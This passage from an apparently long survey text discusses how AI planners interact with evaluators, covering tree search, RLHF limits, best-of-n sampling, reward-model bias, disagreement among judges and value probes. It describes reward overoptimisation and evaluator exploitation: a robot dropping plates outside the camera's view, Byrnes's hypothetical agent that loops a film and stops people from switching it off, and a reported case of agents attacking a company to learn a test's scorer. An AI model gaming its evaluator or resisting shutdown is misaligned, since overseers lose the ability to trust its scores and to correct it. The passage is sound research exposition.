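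As with the table-clearing robot, this bias becomes a problem when values change. Suppose Anna becomes a vegetarian. Her choices change immediately, and she rejects steak each time she thinks of it. But steak may still be among the first dishes she thinks of, and a lentil curry she would now enjoy more may not come to mind. If each dish she thinks of has a 1% chance of being the curry, and she considers four, she has about a 4% chance of considering it. After she has cooked it successfully a few times, the chance per dish might rise to 20%, which would give her about a 59% chance of considering it.

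Anna could also think for longer, but with a 1% chance per dish, she would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of thinking of the curry. A recipe book would help much more, because she could choose from a list instead of having to come up with dishes herself. Similarly, for any planner that has to propose options before an evaluator can judge them, new options have to come from new experience or from somebody who supplies them.

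A test that provides the options will therefore miss difficulties in generating them. Zhang and colleagues make this point about Alzheimer's disease, which damages regions that people use to generate options. A patient may choose sensibly from a list in a clinic but still decide badly at home, where they have to think of the options themselves.

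## What search does with an evaluator's verdicts in AI agents

An AI agent can choose only among the plans it comes up with, so even a perfect evaluator can't select a good plan if the planner proposes none. Searching through more plans makes the agent more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find a bad one that the evaluator overrates.

### Which moves a tree search examines

AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, chooses moves by *tree search*. It starts from the current position many times, follows a line of play a little further each time, and evaluates the position it reaches. At each position $s$ along the way, it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

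$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move $a$. $P(s,a)$ is the *prior*, the probability that a trained policy network gives the move before any search. $N(s)$ is the number of moves the search has tried from this position, and $N(s,a)$ is how many of those were move $a$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search soon stops favoring a move that looked promising but leads to bad positions.

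The search may never try a move with a low prior. Suppose there are two moves, and the search has tried only the first, which has an average evaluation of 0.5. The second move's $Q$ starts at 0. With $c$ fixed at 1.25, the search will try the second move after about 30 visits to the first if its prior is 0.1, but only after about 162,000 visits if its prior is 0.001. With MuZero's 800 simulations per move, a program wouldn't try the second move in the latter case, so it wouldn't play it even if the move won the game at once and the evaluator would score it perfectly.

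AlphaZero's designers reduced this problem by adding random noise to the priors at the start of each search during training, so that unlikely moves are sometimes tried. Training also adjusts the policy network towards the moves that the search favoured. If an unlikely move turns out well, its prior rises, and later searches examine it sooner. The evaluator's past verdicts therefore shape the planner's proposals, much as cached values seem to do in people.

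### What reward fine-tuning can change

Reward fine-tuning, the last stage of RLHF, also depends on what the planner already proposes. Training maximises the evaluator's score $r(x,y)$ minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, or *base policy*, $\pi_0$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the solution in the form below. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one in the earlier formula for RLHF, so a higher value lets the model move further from the base policy:

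$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x) \, e^{\beta r(x,y')}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the solution $\pi^*$, the objective, with its KL penalty now weighted by $1/\beta$, equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

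The evaluator can only scale the base policy's probabilities, because the formula multiplies them. Suppose the table-clearing robot's base policy proposes carrying the cutlery piece by piece 1 time in 1,000, and $\beta$ is 2. If the new evaluator scores that plan one point above every other plan, its probability rises to only 0.7%. The plan needs a lead of about 3.5 points to reach 50%. It would need a lead of 6.9 points if the base policy proposed it 1 time in 1,000,000, and if the base policy never proposed it, its probability would stay at zero whatever its score.

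Actual training is more limited than the formula because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers the model writes during training. An answer it never writes gets no direct reinforcement, whatever score it would have received.

### Best-of-*n* sampling and coverage

Best-of-*n* sampling, in which the evaluator picks one of $n$ answers, leaves the model unchanged. If 1 plan in 1,000 is acceptable, the chance that $n$ plans include at least one acceptable plan is

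$$1 - 0.999^n$$

If a planner proposes an acceptable plan 1 time in 1,000, a set of 100 plans has about a 9.5% chance of including one, so the agent will fail more than 90% of the time even with a perfect evaluator. The planner needs to propose 693 plans for an even chance and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If it proposed acceptable plans 1 time in 20, it would have a 99% chance with 100 plans.

A flawed evaluator makes this worse. Suppose it gives the top score to every acceptable plan, but also to 1% of the unacceptable ones. If about 3 in 3,000 plans are acceptable, about 30 unacceptable plans will also get the top score, and a random pick from the top scorers will be acceptable only about 9% of the time. Drawing more plans won't improve those odds, because both groups grow at the same rate.

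Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far the base policy limits any method of this kind. They compare it with a better policy $\pi^*$ and measure *coverage* by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A high $C$ means poor coverage. If $\pi^*$ proposes only the acceptable plans, in the same proportions as the base policy, then $C$ is 1,000 in the example. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on answers from the base policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of choosing among the base policy's answers, there are cases in which the result falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

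$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \, \varepsilon^2}$$

More computing power can't remove the shortfall. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.08 when $C$ is 1,000, but only 0.01 when $C$ is 16.

The average error over ordinary answers can be small even when the error on a rare answer is large. If the reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000 and wrong by 0.32 about the remaining one, its average squared error is only 0.0001, which makes $\varepsilon$ 0.01. When good plans are rare, a test of the reward model hardly covers them. A weak planner therefore makes it harder to know whether the evaluator is any good, even if the two are separate components.

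### How more search finds the evaluator's errors

*Reward overoptimisation* happens when an agent raises the evaluator's score so far that the true quality of its choices stops improving or falls. A small example shows how a nearly perfect evaluator can cause it. Suppose the table-clearing robot judges plans by a predicted photograph of the table, and its planner proposes three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Share of proposals | Evaluator's score | True value |
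|---|---|---|---|
| Clears some of the table | 89.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Clears all of it | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Drops the plates outside the picture | 0.1% | 8 | −10 |

On a plan drawn at random, the evaluator's score is only 0.018 points too high on average, and a test on 100 random plans would probably find no error at all. But the robot doesn't carry out random plans. It carries out the plan with the highest score among the $n$ it has considered:

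| Plans considered | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | −4.5 |

More search helps at first because it finds plans that clear the whole table. Once nearly every batch contains such a plan, further search mostly finds the plan that breaks the plates. The score rises throughout, so engineers who watched only the score would think the robot was still improving.

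Not every error has this effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses a case in which the score is the true value plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. If the two vary equally, on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in true value. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the highest-scoring of 100 plans has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. For 10,000 plans, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7. More search widens the gap between score and true value, but it never lowers the average true value. That happens only with other kinds of error, such as when the evaluator enormously overrates a few plans.

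### Measurements in language models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the decline carefully. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used most of these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

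They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 100 samples give a $d$ of 1.9 and 60,000 samples give 3.2. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

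Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the damage from overoptimisation, and their values differ between methods. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

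Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's. This goes against the idea that a more capable planner will exploit an evaluator more. In these experiments, the damage depended on the amount of optimisation, which didn't increase just because the model was larger.

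Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. GPT-4 stood in for human judges, deciding how often the trained model's answers won. Correcting for answer length, which such models tend to exploit, didn't remove the problem.

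Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, the greatest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, \, K)}$$

The proof uses a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. When $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, more search will help. When $\log M$ is smaller, the reward model doesn't contain enough information to guide more search, and only more comparisons will help. They help slowly, since by this rule doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

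To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they searched through up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest models, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to separate the two forms, but the square root fitted the results for larger models better. This study and Gao and colleagues' study both measure how well one network approximates another, and people's preferences may be harder to approximate because people are less consistent.

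### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop searching before the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as ending training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. With best-of-*n*, stopping early means choosing a moderate $n$. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from best-of-*n* has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to $C/n$ as good answers become more likely to appear, and the other can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ as the search finds more of the evaluator's errors. The best $n$ balances the two, but it can differ from prompt to prompt and depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which engineers usually don't know. Even with the best $n$, the loss can be of the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ignoring other factors,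 that is a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Huang and colleagues therefore designed InferenceTimePessimism. The method draws many answers, sets a score threshold, and weights each answer above it in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. It then picks an answer at random according to these weights. The weights grow linearly with the score, much more slowly than the exponential in the fine-tuning formula, so a single extreme score can't dominate. If scores run from 0 to 1 and engineers set the method's caution parameter to 0.05, no answer can become more than about 20 times as likely as under the base policy.

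In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-*n* rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while that of the new method levelled off. Engineers still have to choose the caution parameter, but they can then draw as many answers as their computing budget allows. However, the limit applies to good answers as well as overrated ones. A plan that the base policy proposes 1 time in 1,000 can be chosen at most about 2% of the time, even if it is by far the best. Without better information about rare plans, protecting an agent from overrated ones will also make it miss some excellent ones.

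In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that very capable agents need limits on their capability itself. They study objectives that score only outcomes, and compare ignorance of the world with ignorance of the right objective. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly but pursues a randomly chosen objective may rearrange everything around it, probably with terrible results. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two results.

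One paper gives conditions under which almost any outcome-based objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit of information, so 300,000 comparisons provide less than 40 kilobytes. If the agent's capability is limited by the right amount, it avoids catastrophe and achieves valuable outcomes, much as the table-clearing robot did best when it considered 30 plans.

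The argument assumes that nearly everything a powerful agent could bring about is far worse than the present state of the world. That is plausible for an agent that can remake its surroundings, but less plausible for a program that can only suggest text for people to read. The argument also leaves engineers to find the right limit, which they can't determine from the evaluator's score.

### Byrnes's criticism of LeCun's planner

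In 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that LeCun's proposed agent would search for errors in its own evaluator. LeCun says little about how to write the social terms in the intrinsic cost, so Byrnes had to guess. He imagines that people label video frames by how happy or distressed the humans in them are, and that engineers train a network on these labels and freeze it inside the cost module. His argument then runs as follows:

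1. The labels cover only the situations in the recordings, so the frozen network has to extrapolate to anything new.
2. The critic learns from costs the agent has already experienced, so it has to extrapolate too.
3. Both will misjudge some unfamiliar situations, and will sometimes predict a cost that is far too low.
4. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it will tend to find these mistakes. An agent that can invent new technology has more unusual plans to choose from, and therefore more mistakes within its reach.

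In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent discovers that films of happy people lower its cost. It edits them and finds that certain odd textures lower the cost much further. It then plays the result in a loop and has a reason to stop anyone who might switch the film off.

LeCun's planner revises its plans with much the same calculation that researchers use to find tiny changes to a picture that make an image classifier mislabel it. This similarity supports Byrnes's fourth step. The planner has less freedom than those researchers because it can change only its actions, not individual pixels. Experiments would be needed to find out how many of the evaluator's errors it could reach by acting, and Byrnes offers examples but no measurements. He also considers a penalty for unfamiliar plans. He sees some promise in this, but thinks the obvious versions would stop the agent from learning and doing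 research.

Roman Leventov's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to the architecture. This module records how much social terms and self-interested terms, such as battery power, usually contribute to the cost of a plan. Energy use will normally determine how a robot reaches for a cupboard handle, but its plan for the whole day should depend mostly on the people around it. If self-interested terms unexpectedly dominate the plan for the day, or if the situation is entirely new, the controller makes the agent plan again at a higher level or adjusts the part that proposes plans. Leventov also suggests adding critics that check whether a plan's ethics, science and reasoning are sound.

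He doesn't claim this would guarantee safety, and says the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. The controller's alarm for selfishness would also miss the case in Byrnes's example, because a film that deceives the social term makes the plan look *more* altruistic than usual. Its alarm for new situations might still work. Extra critics would help more if their mistakes were independent, since a bad plan would have to get past all of them at once. Critics trained on similar data would probably share many mistakes. A commenter raised the more basic objection that, even if only one person's opinion of sound reasoning mattered, he wouldn't know what code to write for such a critic.

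### Turner's argument against optimising evaluations

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that better evaluators are the wrong remedy. Suppose engineers want an AI to make diamonds. They build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, then train the actor to find the plans with the highest grades. If the training succeeds completely, the actor's goal is high grades. It will make diamonds when that is the best way to get a high grade, but it will choose a plan that makes none if the grader overrates that plan enough.

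Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, so he has a reason to look for ways to mislead her. The other wants to work hard. When he notices that talking about video games will distract him in class, he walks away from the conversation. He never searches for the plan that his mother, or even he himself, would rate highest.

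Turner's argument is about what an agent aims at after training. He doesn't object to using scores during training, since a reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. A misleading plan can get a high grade from a grader that works exactly as its engineers built it, so his argument doesn't require the actor to break into the grader and change its output. He estimated about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent actor, but this is a personal judgement. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had attacked an outside company during a test, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked.

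In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner explains why he thinks the second child's values can be imperfect. The child's values guide his search for plans, including which plans he considers next, but maximising them is not the goal of the search. An agent that can think about its own thinking would avoid plans likely to mislead it, because being misled would get in the way of what it values. Turner accepts that such an agent can still make mistakes, though it wouldn't be looking for them. For example, the child might die after asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking.

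Critics replied that engineers could easily instil the wrong value. If engineers mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an agent for a plan that produced them, the agent may come to value pictures. It will then pursue pictures as effectively as it would have pursued diamonds, even with no grader to mislead. Considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe either, since its safety depends on how it came up with those plans. The critics added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the actor can't find its remaining errors.

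They also questioned whether an agent with its own values would avoid searching for errors. Suppose an AI that values diamonds finds a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It has to decide whether the result still counts as a diamond, and searching for ever cheaper methods will keep producing doubtful cases. Turner answers that this agent wants to get the doubtful cases right, while an agent that seeks high grades benefits from getting them wrong.

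One of Turner's defenders pointed out that both designs can go wrong in training, but only the agent that seeks high grades also has a goal that rewards misleading plans. This is a good reason to prefer Turner's design if training is equally reliable for both. If it is much easier to build an accurate grader than to instil a value, the grade-seeking design could be better. Nobody in the debate had measurements of how hard either task is.

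Turner's design would also give up much of the separation between planner and evaluator. The second child's values influence what he notices, which plans he considers and when he stops thinking. Valuation seems to work similarly when people come up with options. Engineers who later wanted to change such an agent's values would have no single component to replace.

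## Reward models and judges built from pretrained language models

Engineers can at least replace a separate evaluator. For language models, however, developers usually build the evaluator from the same kind of pretrained network as the planner, and sometimes from the same network. The evaluator can then have preferences from pretraining, even though people expect it to contain only their own preferences.

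### Why evaluators need the planner's knowledge

The table-clearing robot's reward function could be short because the world model had already predicted what each plan would do. A reward model for text receives only a prompt and an answer, so it must also predict the consequences of following the answer. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom. One answer recommends bleach, and another recommends bleach mixed with vinegar, which gives off toxic chlorine gas. Even an evaluator that weights health above everything else will score the two answers about equally if it hasn't learned that the mixture is dangerous.

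Preference data can't supply all the knowledge a reward model needs, since even 100,000 comparisons would leave out most of chemistry, medicine and law. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, which already has much of this knowledge, and replace the part that predicts the next piece of text with one that outputs a score. A judge that applies a constitution needs the same knowledge, because it can't apply a rule against causing harm unless it can recognise harm.

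### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test of such models. Six were built from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models.

An earlier study used these reward models to score every *token* (a word or fragment that a model processes as a unit) in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

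To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues used word lists compiled by psychologists. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while *communion* words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. They had each reward model score 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

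When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. This suggests that the scores reflect something like approval, because a model that simply gave agency words high scores would have done so for either prompt. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43), so the two groups overlapped considerably.

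The preferences are also relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. These top scores have the most influence on a language model trained against the evaluator.

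The results were less clear for a second set of word lists, on moral themes. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. For those themes, the scores may reflect how readily a model associates the words with extremes, whether good or bad.

### The difference in the pretrained models

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The pattern matched that of the reward models. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it existed before anyone trained the models on human preferences.

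They also expressed the whole difference between two language models as a reward. Reward fine-tuning multiplies a base model's probabilities by $e^{\beta r}$, so anyone who knows the probabilities before and after can solve for $r$:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Fine-tuning model $\pi_1$ on this *implicit reward* would turn it into model $\pi_2$. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Direct preference optimisation uses the same relationship to avoid needing a separate reward model.

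Christian and colleagues compared Gemma's and Llama's probabilities for each token by multiplying the natural logarithm of their ratio by their average. The average keeps tokens that neither model would produce from scoring highly. For example, if Gemma answers "Freedom" 2% of the time and Llama 40% of the time, the log-ratio is 3.0. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama has a log-ratio of 6.9. After multiplying by the average, "Freedom" scores 0.21 × 3.0 = 0.63, and the meaningless token scores almost zero. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure identified all ten.

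Christian and colleagues ranked 85,517 tokens shared by the two small models according to how much more Llama favoured them than Gemma did. "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. They repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, up to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap usually grew with model size, so a developer who chose a bigger pretrained model for its greater knowledge might also get a stronger bias.

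An implicit reward exists for almost any two language models, so finding one doesn't show that either model has goals. Gemma's high probability for "Love" may be only a prediction of what people tend to write. But when developers turn the network into a reward model, that prediction seems to influence its scores, so any bias in it also affects the training of a model that learns from those scores.

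### How much preference data changes the bias

The ten reward models differed in training as well as origin, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same preference data and settings for both. The preference data came from one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and from samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a much larger dataset.

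During training on 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families" and the Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice". About a third of the way through, the rankings settled and the gap stopped shrinking. More passes through the same data would probably not have closed it.

With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models became small, and the choice of dataset mattered little. However, reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from both other families at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from another research group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group had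 used a method designed to preserve the network's ability to write text, which may have preserved the bias as well.

These experiments cover only small models, single-word answers and two dimensions of value. Christian and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, so training the whole network might remove more of the bias. The results are still clear evidence that an evaluator's knowledge and preferences are entangled. A developer who replaces the pretrained model an evaluator is built on, perhaps to improve its knowledge of chemistry, also changes its preferences, unless there is enough preference data to override the difference.

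In RLHF, the bias can enter through both the KL penalty and a reward model initialized from the same network. If both favor "Freedom", neither will correct the other.

### Different readings of the same constitution

A written constitution does not fully avoid this problem. Its text is separate from any model, but a model still has to decide what each principle means in a particular case.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree unanimously in more than 85%.

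Five judges who each independently gave the usual verdict 87% of the time would still fail to be unanimous in about half the cases. Agreement between pairs of judges is easier to interpret. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% and OpenAI's o3 in 36%. Pairs of judges agreed 68 to 77% of the time, compared with about 52% if they had flagged responses at random at these rates.

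In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it noncompliant because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. In another case, o3 was stricter, objecting to a response about bank loans because it lacked a financial disclaimer, while Claude accepted it. Zhang and colleagues designed their prompts to bring values into conflict, so the judges probably agree more often on ordinary requests.

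Some of the disagreement between judges is also noise. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had several models decide which of two answers a principle favoured. When two models both considered the principle relevant, they chose the same answer 72% of the time. When one model judged the same cases again, it matched its earlier choice 80.5% of the time. The choice of model therefore accounts for about 8 of the 28 points of disagreement, and the rest would remain even if developers never changed the judge.

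A list of principles also doesn't specify which one takes priority when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues combined the verdicts on separate principles by majority vote, and compared the results with those of a language model that read the whole list and made an overall judgment. The two methods agreed 73% of the time. A model that reads the whole list may settle conflicts using its own preferences, which nobody can inspect by reading the list.

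### Judges that favour related models

Judges can also be biased towards answers from particular models. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because of this bias or because those answers are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that this preference mostly tracked the quality of the answers, so they compared different judges on the same answers. They used two models from each of four families, so that no judge scored its own writing, and collected 9,312 judgements.

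| Family that wrote the answers | Support from a judge in the same family | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |

The simple measure made Yi look unbiased because the Yi judge supported Yi's answers no more than the others. But the other judges rated Yi's answers well below average. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for human quality ratings on some of the answers, the same-family advantage did not shrink.

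The most likely explanation is that judges favor answers they find easier to predict. On average, judges gave each token of an answer from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how predictable the answers were, the estimated same-family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the effect, since a judge might also find good answers easier to predict. If predictability does cause it, the probabilities that lead a planner to propose an answer also make a judge from the same family more likely to favor it.

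Other studies found a similar preference for a model's own answers. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a 2024 study found that this preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names offers little protection, because the bias was strong when the names were hidden and only about 8% weaker when they were shown. However, *UDA* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, some judges overrated their own answers by up to 90% and others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

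The judges' verdicts can depend on the order of the answers, a simpler fault that may do more damage for many purposes. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judges named a different winner 55% of the time.

### What reduces these biases

Besides using more preference data, developers can use judges from unrelated families. This works best when the panel is balanced, so that no candidate is related to more of the judges than another. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that difference was ordinary disagreement, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2 to 13% of results.

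A balanced panel doesn't remove the bias completely, because some families favour their own answers more than others do. A panel of all four families would still favour Gemma over Llama by roughly one point, based on the figures in the table. Judges from different families can also make the same mistakes. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Guneet Kohli in which nine judges amounted to only about two effective votes.

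Making rules clearer has had mixed results. He and colleagues told their five judges how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. These instructions generally made the judges more consistent on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, though which instruction helped depended on the rule.

Rewriting the rules seemed to work even better, and almost eliminated disagreement on another five. But He and colleagues tested the rewritten rules on a single model instructed to interpret them in 12 different ways, so their result doesn't show that different models would agree. Clifford and colleagues tested refined principles across models, and agreement on which answer a principle favoured rose only from 72% to 73%. The refined principles helped more with combining verdicts, where agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose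 from 73% to 78%.

Changing what a rule requires can also make judgments more consistent. One of He and colleagues' original rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revised rule requires only that a response not promote or condone them. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a soup recipe obeys the original rule, but it clearly obeys the revised one. Most of the people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, even though the revised rule no longer requires a model to speak out against torture.

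Explicit scoring criteria do less to reduce judges' favouritism toward their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken this preference. It also cites a 2026 study by José Pombal and colleagues in which the preference persisted even with fully objective rubrics.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that a constitution include human decisions about particular cases, drawn from many contexts and cultures, to illustrate its principles. Developers could also use such cases to test a new judge before it replaces an old one. If the new judge decided the home-school case differently, they would know that the standard had changed even though nobody had edited the constitution.

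## Value estimates and trained values inside language models

Engineers can inspect and replace a separate reward model or judge. A language model may also contain its own evaluations, in the same weights that produce its answers. Researchers have looked for two kinds: value estimates, such as a forecast of whether an answer will turn out right, and standards instilled by training, such as a disposition to refuse harmful requests. A model could make accurate forecasts without having any lasting standards of its own.

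### Units that forecast success

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from this list. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, then tested how few of the numbers the probes needed. They call each position in the list a neuron.

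The probe estimates the value of a partly written answer $s_t$:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\, r \mid s_t \,]$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the finished answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 7 out of 10 continuations from some point would end in the right answer, the value there is 0.7. Xu and colleagues trained the probe by temporal-difference learning, ranked the neurons by how heavily the probe weighted them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The forecast hardly got worse, and they report that less than 1% of the neurons were enough to make it. The highest-ranked neurons were often the same across different sets of problems, and across two models fine-tuned from the same base.

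The forecasts are only moderately accurate when the probe reads the hidden state before the model has written anything. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy as the probability that a problem the model solves gets a higher forecast than one it fails, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe averaged 0.67 over four models and two sets of problems, compared with 0.62 for a forecast based only on the length of the question. For the smallest model, question length did better than the probe. The neurons may therefore partly track how hard a problem looks. By the end of an answer, the probe's accuracy was mostly above 0.8.

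A second probe predicted how much each new paragraph of an answer raised or lowered the chance of success, which corresponds to the temporal-difference error. Xu and colleagues call the neurons behind this prediction "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain. One such neuron's activity rose sharply when the model reached a key step and dipped when the model made a mistake. The researchers trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so the result covers only large changes.

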